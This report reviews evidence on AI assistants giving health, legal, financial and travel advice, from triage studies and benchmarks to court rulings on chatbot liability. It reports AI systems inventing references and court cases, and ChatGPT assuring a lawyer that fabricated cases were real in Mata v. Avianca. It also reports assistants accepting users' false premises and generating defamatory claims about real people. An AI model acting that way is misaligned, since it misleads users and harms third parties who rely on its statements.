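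The models also made things up. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two others, it began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. But much of the failure was in communication. Users left out symptoms and then overlooked correct suggestions, and both problems would have remained even if the models had never hallucinated.

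Standard tests would not have revealed these problems. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than real people did. Their results on a scenario also did not predict how well real people would do at naming conditions. A developer who tests a health assistant only on simulated users could easily miss these problems.

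All three models are now old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Current models know more and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better. Answering that would require repeating the experiment with current models and a control group.

### Newer models and real symptoms

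In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their real symptoms to an experimental Google assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the assistant. One let the user lead the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, either following a standard medical interview or choosing their own questions.

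Some participants later reported what a health professional had diagnosed. The researchers counted the assistant as right if that diagnosis was among the five it had listed. The two versions based on standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. This supports the idea that much of the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment was avoidable, because an assistant can ask about symptoms that users don't think to mention.

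Breda and colleagues also had family doctors read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses. Another doctor compared two doctors' lists with the assistant's, without knowing who had written each one. The doctor ranked the assistant's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The odds that the assistant's list contained the reported diagnosis were 2.56 times those for the doctors' lists.

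The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could neither examine the patient nor ask their own questions. Only 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. Breda and colleagues found that this group was similar to the rest in age, sex and weight. A further survey of 1,509 people recruited outside Fitbit gave a similar accuracy of 72.6%. But the study measured whether the right diagnosis was on a list, not whether users recognised it or got suitable care, which users in the earlier experiment often failed to do.

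Every participant in *SymptomAI* used AI, so the results can't show whether the assistant was better than a web search. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has the same limitation because it had no group that prepared without AI. The study ran through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026 and compared two structured assistants, which help people prepare for a medical appointment, with a chatbot that had only minimal instructions. The two structured assistants performed similarly. Preparing for an appointment is a promising use because a doctor then has a chance to catch the assistant's mistakes.

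### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning how urgently it told people to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used written scenarios and involved no patients. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 prompts.

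ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It underestimated 51.6% of emergencies, each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, though it never sent those people to the emergency department.

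The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

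In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Across both tests, it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both 52% and 17% depend on the mix of conditions that the researchers chose, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general. Although ChatGPT Health recognised the textbook emergencies, it missed some in which the patient was still fairly stable but getting worse.

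Two other findings don't depend on those four emergency scenarios. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. ChatGPT Health also didn't consistently display a banner with a crisis line for people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, which don't make such a patient any safer.

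### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Advisory Board (2026). The company designed the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions and give more context, but the test allowed only one response. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no safer, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The conversations that Bean and colleagues collected support both sides. Users did omit important symptoms, but some added them later, sometimes because the model asked.

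Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 basic scenarios from the Mount Sinai study to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They first used the original prompts, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow questions, and then changed the wording and the answer format separately.

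| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 scenarios | Emergencies underestimated, four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original prompts, the six models underestimated emergencies at a far lower rate than the headline figure for ChatGPT Health. It is fairer to compare them with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same four basic prompts, where it underestimated the urgency once. When the message was in a patient's words and the answer was free-form, the rate rose back to 50%. Despite OpenAI's objection to the format, a more natural test doesn't necessarily give better results.

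The scoring of errors in those free answers is debatable. For the diabetic emergency without measurements, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were two of the six models under test. They scored only the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". All the free answers they marked as not urgent enough were in that category. A doctor who reviewed 23 answers from across the study rated 20 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

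About 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard such an answer as a reasonable first step in a conversation. They consider the most important missing experiment to be a test in which the patient gives scripted replies. Their study was limited because one doctor did the reviewing and the researchers ran each prompt only once or twice per model.

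But a plan with several conditions can be hard for a frightened person to follow. *CARE-Bench* criticises a May 2026 reply from GPT-5.5 for not making the immediate action easy for a lay user to identify. It also cites an older US survey in which only 12% of adults had proficient health literacy. If users tend to miss the right diagnosis in a list of two or three, some will probably miss the sentence telling them to go to hospital. An assistant can reduce this risk by putting the immediate action in the first line and the conditions that would change it underneath.

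Stated confidence doesn't help users spot a bad triage decision. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underestimated. Newer models aren't necessarily better at triage. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 OpenAI models ten times on each of 45 scenarios and found no overall improvement in the newer models. The highest score was 78%, by o1-mini.

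### Leading questions and invented references

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026 examined the content of medical answers rather than triage. The auditors asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and collected 250 answers. They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, meaning the answer could plausibly steer a user towards something ineffective or harmful. No patients took part, and nobody acted on the answers.

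The auditors wrote their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatments. The 49.6% therefore measures how the chatbots coped with leading questions, not the share of ordinary medical answers that are wrong. Some users also ask leading questions, especially if they have already read that a treatment works. The auditors tested the versions available in February 2025, so the figure is almost two years old.

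The auditors also asked for references, and none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list. Some references were invented. Invented references are a particular problem in medicine because a list of journal articles makes advice look well supported, and users won't learn that the articles don't exist unless they look for them. Even a real article may be unreliable, as the hoax papers about an invented eye disease showed.

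Ordinary questions produce very different results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient would ask them. They flagged hallucinations in at most 0.7% of cases for each assistant. The study was small, and "problematic" is a much broader category than "hallucination", so the two figures don't contradict each other. Developers need both kinds of test, because an assistant that is reliable on neutral questions may still give users the answer they want even when it is wrong.

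### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented case of physical harm after medical advice from a chatbot involves a 60-year-old man, whose doctors described it in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing the salt with sodium bromide he bought online.

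Bromide was once a common sedative, but it is toxic if it builds up in the body. The man's blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of it per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He became increasingly paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and tried to leave the hospital, so the doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. He recovered and went home after about three weeks.

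The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked, what the answer was or whether he ignored a warning. From the dates, they thought he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

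This may not have been a hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the answer could have been true for a chemist but dangerous for someone planning a meal. If so, the failure resembles the brain haemorrhage case, where the model also answered an incomplete question without finding out what the user needed. Comparing each statement with a reliable source would not catch this kind of failure, but asking whether the user planned to eat the substitute probably would.

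A single case can't show how often such harm occurs. This one came to light because the symptoms were dramatic and the man told his doctors about ChatGPT. A patient who delays a visit because of a chatbot's false reassurance may never mention it, and a patient who gets to hospital in time on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to appear in a medical journal. Case reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm is possible but poor evidence of the balance between harm and benefit.

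### Whether lay people can recognise bad advice

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and some by a language model. Doctors had already classified the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell whether a doctor or the model had written an answer. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the potentially harmful advice in them.

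The model was an early one, and participants judged answers to other people's questions. A person who knows their own body might notice when an answer doesn't fit. But inaccurate answers from current models are probably better written, and so harder to recognise.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* offers newer evidence, though from only ten lay people. They rated all three assistants favourably and almost equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated those answers as more accurate and complete. They placed more trust in Gemini's answers when doctors rated them as more accurate, so their trust was not always misplaced. With so few raters, either pattern could be a coincidence.

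Bean and colleagues found a similar gap between satisfaction and results. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions. They could not have known this, because nobody told them the right answers. In everyday life, many minor illnesses get better without treatment, so a user may credit advice that made no difference.

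### HealthBench and current models

Most of the evidence in favour of assistants comes from scored conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for good replies to these conversations, such as including an important warning or asking for missing information. Another model, GPT-4.1, then judges which criteria each reply meets. A score of 60% means the replies earned 60% of the available points, not that 40% of the replies were wrong.

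HealthBench no longer separates current models well. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists three scores from 2026, all between 55.8 and 57.0 after adjustment for reply length. For this reason, *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reviewed 388 medical tests, left HealthBench out of the first version of its index in November. Newer models don't always score higher. On the mental-health conversations in HealthBench, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scores Claude Fable 5 at 59.1% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, at 62.0%.

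HealthBench Professional is a harder test, with 525 questions from clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 in its basic form. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the questions came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so the test was probably harder for the models than ordinary questions would be.

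*InclusionMed* ran the same test on newer models. The table shows some of its results by type of question.

| Model, November 2026 | Communicating with patients | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
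| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

All ten leading models did best on questions about communicating with patients. They were generally weaker on calculation and on safety and ethics, where scores also varied most. An assistant can therefore explain a treatment well and still be unreliable about the dose. Every model found treatment planning harder than assessment and diagnosis, which is a reason to set a higher confidence threshold for recommending a treatment than for suggesting a possible diagnosis.

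These were clinicians' questions, with the medical details that a clinician knows to include. *InclusionMed* found no suitable test aimed mainly at patients and the public, and only 79 of the 388 tests it reviewed involved more than one round of conversation. The rise in scores shows that models have become better at answering well-posed medical questions, but not that they have solved the problems Bean and colleagues found, which arose because users asked incomplete questions and overlooked good suggestions.

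OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides some evidence that is closer to ordinary use. Doctors reviewed 3,500 responses to representative health conversations, comparing AI models' answers with those of other doctors. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, above the other doctors. It missed warning signs less often and was less likely to fail to ask for context it needed. This is encouraging because these failures matter most in triage, but the judges were again doctors reading the answers, not patients acting on them.

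In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, according to its automatic monitoring of real conversations. It did not publish the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9%, for example, or from 1% to 0.29%. The first would leave ten times as many responses with possible errors as the second, a large difference when hundreds of millions of people ask health questions every week.

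### Compared with a search engine or no advice

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented, inconsistent and hard for lay people to judge. It also notes that web search results can give prominence to severe or unlikely illnesses and make people more anxious. Breda and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 23 older symptom checkers, which ask a fixed series of questions. These listed the right diagnosis first only 34% of the time. The results of *SymptomAI* aren't directly comparable because they use a looser standard, in which the right diagnosis can appear anywhere among five suggestions.

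In the one experiment here that compared chatbots with people's usual sources, the usual sources did as well or better. But many people in the control group used the National Health Service website, which is free, well edited and written for the public. People with no equivalent site in their language might gain more from a chatbot. The models in that experiment are also two years old, while the quality of the website has presumably changed little since then. A comparison with current models could easily give a different result, but none of the newer studies described here includes a group that used only a search engine.

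For some users, the realistic alternative to an assistant is no advice. In the Gallup survey described earlier, 14% of recent users of AI health information said they could not afford a doctor's visit. An assistant can explain a lab result to them in plain language at night, answer follow-up questions and tell them which symptoms would justify the cost of a visit. A fair test for this group would compare whether people with and without an assistant get suitable care.

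The same advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose an assistant tells two people with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One had planned to wait a week but goes the next morning instead. The other was about to leave for the emergency department but stays at home instead. Both answers are the same error by the Mount Sinai standard, but the first person is better off for having used the assistant, while the second may be in danger.

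A developer can't tell from the answer alone whether a user was already planning to go to hospital, but the assistant can ask. It needs much stronger evidence to talk someone out of a trip they have already started than to encourage someone else to go. An unnecessary visit usually does less harm than a missed emergency, but the bill may be a serious harm to an uninsured patient.

Few studies have measured these outcomes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which both experts and non-experts judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete medical questions to be correct. According to the review, the researchers did not measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late. John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health quoted by Advisory Board, wants controlled trials before companies release products that affect life-and-death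 decisions, to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms. Such a trial would have to follow two groups of people with real symptoms for weeks, one using a current assistant and the other a search engine, and count delayed treatments and unnecessary visits in each.

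## Handling legal, financial and travel questions, and who pays for errors

Whether a British traveller to France must have travel insurance depends on whether they need a visa. Many legal, financial and travel questions depend on a detail like this, such as the user's country, the date or the small print of a contract. Users often leave it out because they don't know that it matters. They may discover the mistake in the answer only after making a decision, when an airline refuses to let them board or the tax office sends a penalty. Few users have a lawyer or an accountant to ask beforehand.

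Most of these errors cost the user money, which someone could in principle pay back. Courts have begun to decide when the company behind the chatbot must repay the user, who otherwise bears the loss.

### How assistants do on consumer questions

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts, some from its money and legal helplines, marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which largely meant giving suitable warnings. Perplexity had the highest combined score (71%), followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). A correct answer could lose marks for being unclear or for failing to recommend professional advice, so these scores aren't accuracy rates.

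In many of the individual mistakes, the assistant gave a rule without its condition. Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews wrote that customers with slow broadband can leave any contract without penalty, which is true only if the provider has signed a voluntary code. Copilot wrote that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is mandatory for the Schengen area, but only people travelling on a visa are required to have it.

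Other answers accepted a mistake in the question. The experts asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. Some answers were risky without being false. Gemini suggested withholding money from a bad builder, but Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

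All six tools have changed since then, but Full Fact's 2026 test of civic questions showed that assistants still leave out conditions. A developer can prevent some of these errors by having the assistant state the condition ("if your provider has signed the code") or ask one question before it answers.

Which? commissioned a survey of 4,189 UK adults, in which 17% relied on AI for financial advice and 12% always or often relied on it for legal advice.

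### Invented court cases

People who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody to check a legal argument before a judge reads it. Felicity Harber, a British taxpayer, appealed without a lawyer against a penalty of about £3,265 for not reporting a capital gain on a property. She gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won, but none existed. In December 2023 the tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had produced them, and accepted that Harber hadn't known they were false. She would have lost the appeal anyway, but the tax authority and the tribunal wasted time on the citations.

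Legal citations follow a fixed format, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist. Asking the model whether the case is real does not verify it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of rulings that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 400 entries by the autumn of 2025, many of them involving people without a lawyer. The list can't show how often AI-invented material appears in court documents, because it includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a judge mentioned, and nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI.

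### Travellers who trusted the answer

In August 2025 the Spanish influencers Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid missed a flight to Puerto Rico. In a video from the airport, Caldass said she had asked ChatGPT and learned that they didn't need a visa. This was correct, but because Puerto Rico is a US territory, Spanish visitors without a visa need an online travel authorisation. A more helpful answer would have covered everything they needed to board.

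ChatGPT wrongly told Mark Pollard, an Australian writer, that he could enter Chile without a visa, and he couldn't board his flight to a conference there. Dana Yao and her husband told the BBC that they had waited for sunset on a Japanese mountain because ChatGPT said the last cable car down was at 17:30, but it had already closed. These accounts come from the travellers themselves, so it isn't certain exactly what they asked.

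If the false answer had come from an airline's own website, these travellers would have had a much clearer claim for their losses.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling of this kind. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied well within the 90 days.

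Air Canada refused. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline explained that it didn't give the discount after travel. An employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description, though news reports often attribute it to the airline.

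Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline couldn't explain why customers should trust the correct page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

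He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so the award was $10 too low.)

The decision has limits as a precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it. The airline also didn't describe how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have come from an incorrect script rather than a hallucination. This made no difference to the tribunal, since a company is responsible for a false statement on its website whatever produced it.

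### When a company's own chatbot hallucinates

A German court applied similar reasoning to a modern AI chatbot in May 2026. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had a website chatbot that answered questions and could book appointments. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has any specialist qualification. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany.

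The regional consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued Aesthetify under the law against misleading commercial practices and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the texts behind it contained no false claims about the directors. If the last point is right, the model generated the false claim.

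The judges ruled that the chatbot was merely a technical tool the company used to talk to customers. After the association complained, Aesthetify had its contractor add an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The false claims stopped. The judges took this as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have taken the same steps before launching it. A beauty clinic should also have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications.

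The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It did not decide whether a company is also liable for statements that a user provokes with leading questions. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling wasn't final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

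The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision by June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the claimant was partly at fault.

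Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to be harmed. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

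### False statements about real people

A clinic can list the facts its chatbot must get right, but the developer of a general assistant can't do this for every person and company users might ask about. The main cases against developers come from people who were the subject of a false statement, rather than from users who acted on one.

**Walters v. OpenAI.** In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

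The judge gave three independent reasons. First, Georgia law requires that people could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), and she decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it can be inaccurate, she wrote in a passage quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Second, she found no negligence by OpenAI and no "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Third, Walters had no damages to recover. The first reason depends heavily on the reader. Riehl was a professional who knew about the warnings and soon established that the claim was false, but a landlord checking a prospective tenant might have believed it.

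In May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), reached a very different result in a case against Google. When people typed a German publisher's name into the search engine, Google suggested adding "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. The model had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated firms. The first source listed in the Overview was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company.

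*A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because the overview was Google's own content. It had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked the overview against those pages. The judges added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claims.

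The injunction covers most of the disputed statements. It is an interim order, and Google announced an appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

The American activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape and a false criminal record. A Google spokesman had replied that the suit mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that the company had dealt with them in 2023.

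In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. It did not find Google liable, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, and Google had accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck alleges that output from Google's AI indicated that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this output is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole complaint is that its AI makes things up. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, which settled in August 2025.

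Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), featuring the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, concludes that this protection doesn't extend to text that a company's own AI generates.

Whether the company knew about the error is important in all these disputes. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023 and sent two legal notices in the weeks before the statements at issue. The Munich publishers complained by letter, email and online form, but a similar overview still appeared eight days after their first complaint. The Munich judges considered whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but didn't need to decide. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that courts will treat inaction after a complaint as evidence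 of recklessness. A complaints channel that leads to quick corrections therefore helps the people affected and gives the developer some legal protection.

**Data-protection complaints.** The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details such as his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf and asked for a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

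A similar complaint in 2024 concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct it. A model that guesses a birthday may have no stored entry to correct, as a database would, so the practical remedies are to supply the right date through search or to make the model decline to answer.

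### What disclaimers and terms of use achieve

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but didn't help the German defendants. Aesthetify argued that users know AI makes mistakes and will check its answers. The Hamm judges found no evidence for this and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted its answers. Google argued in Munich that users could check the links. The judges there replied that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

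Warren and colleagues found that very few of the users they surveyed always checked a chatbot's answers, which supports the German judges' view of how people behave. But the Georgia ruling doesn't depend on typical behaviour, because it concerned one well-informed reader.

A disclaimer is therefore most likely to protect a company when the reader demonstrably saw it and the answer itself gave reasons for doubt. Small print under every answer gives much less protection, but it could still reduce an award where the law considers the claimant's own carelessness, as AB 316 allows.

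Terms of use are contracts, so they can limit claims by users but not by people who sue as outsiders, as Walters and the Munich publishers did. In its 2025 terms for US users, OpenAI told them not to rely on answers as their only source of truth and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past 12 months, whichever was greater. A user who had paid nothing and lost a $1,000 flight could claim at most $100 under these terms. Consumer law limits such clauses. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

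### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

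The directive will nevertheless do little for someone who misses a flight or pays a tax penalty, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who was poisoned after following an assistant's medical advice would have a better chance of compensation, but the developer could still argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product.

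The EU's Court of Justice made this distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court ruled that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A court will have to decide whether an assistant's false answer is more like the newspaper's advice or a fault in the software.

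In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules. Claims for financial losses therefore still depend on each country's law.

### How much liability developers should bear

Developers argue that broad liability would make assistants less useful. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. Aesthetify's filter illustrates the problem, because the company also advertised real specialists among its current and former staff, and a chatbot that can't use the word presumably can't tell patients about them. Developers also fear many expensive lawsuits over errors they can reduce but not eliminate.

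*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), published on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, takes the other side and calls liability one of the public's most important ways to demand accuracy. The Munich case gives this view some support. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had presented nothing to show this. By then, Google's overview had become more accurate in this instance. New versions still named the publisher but warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious firms.

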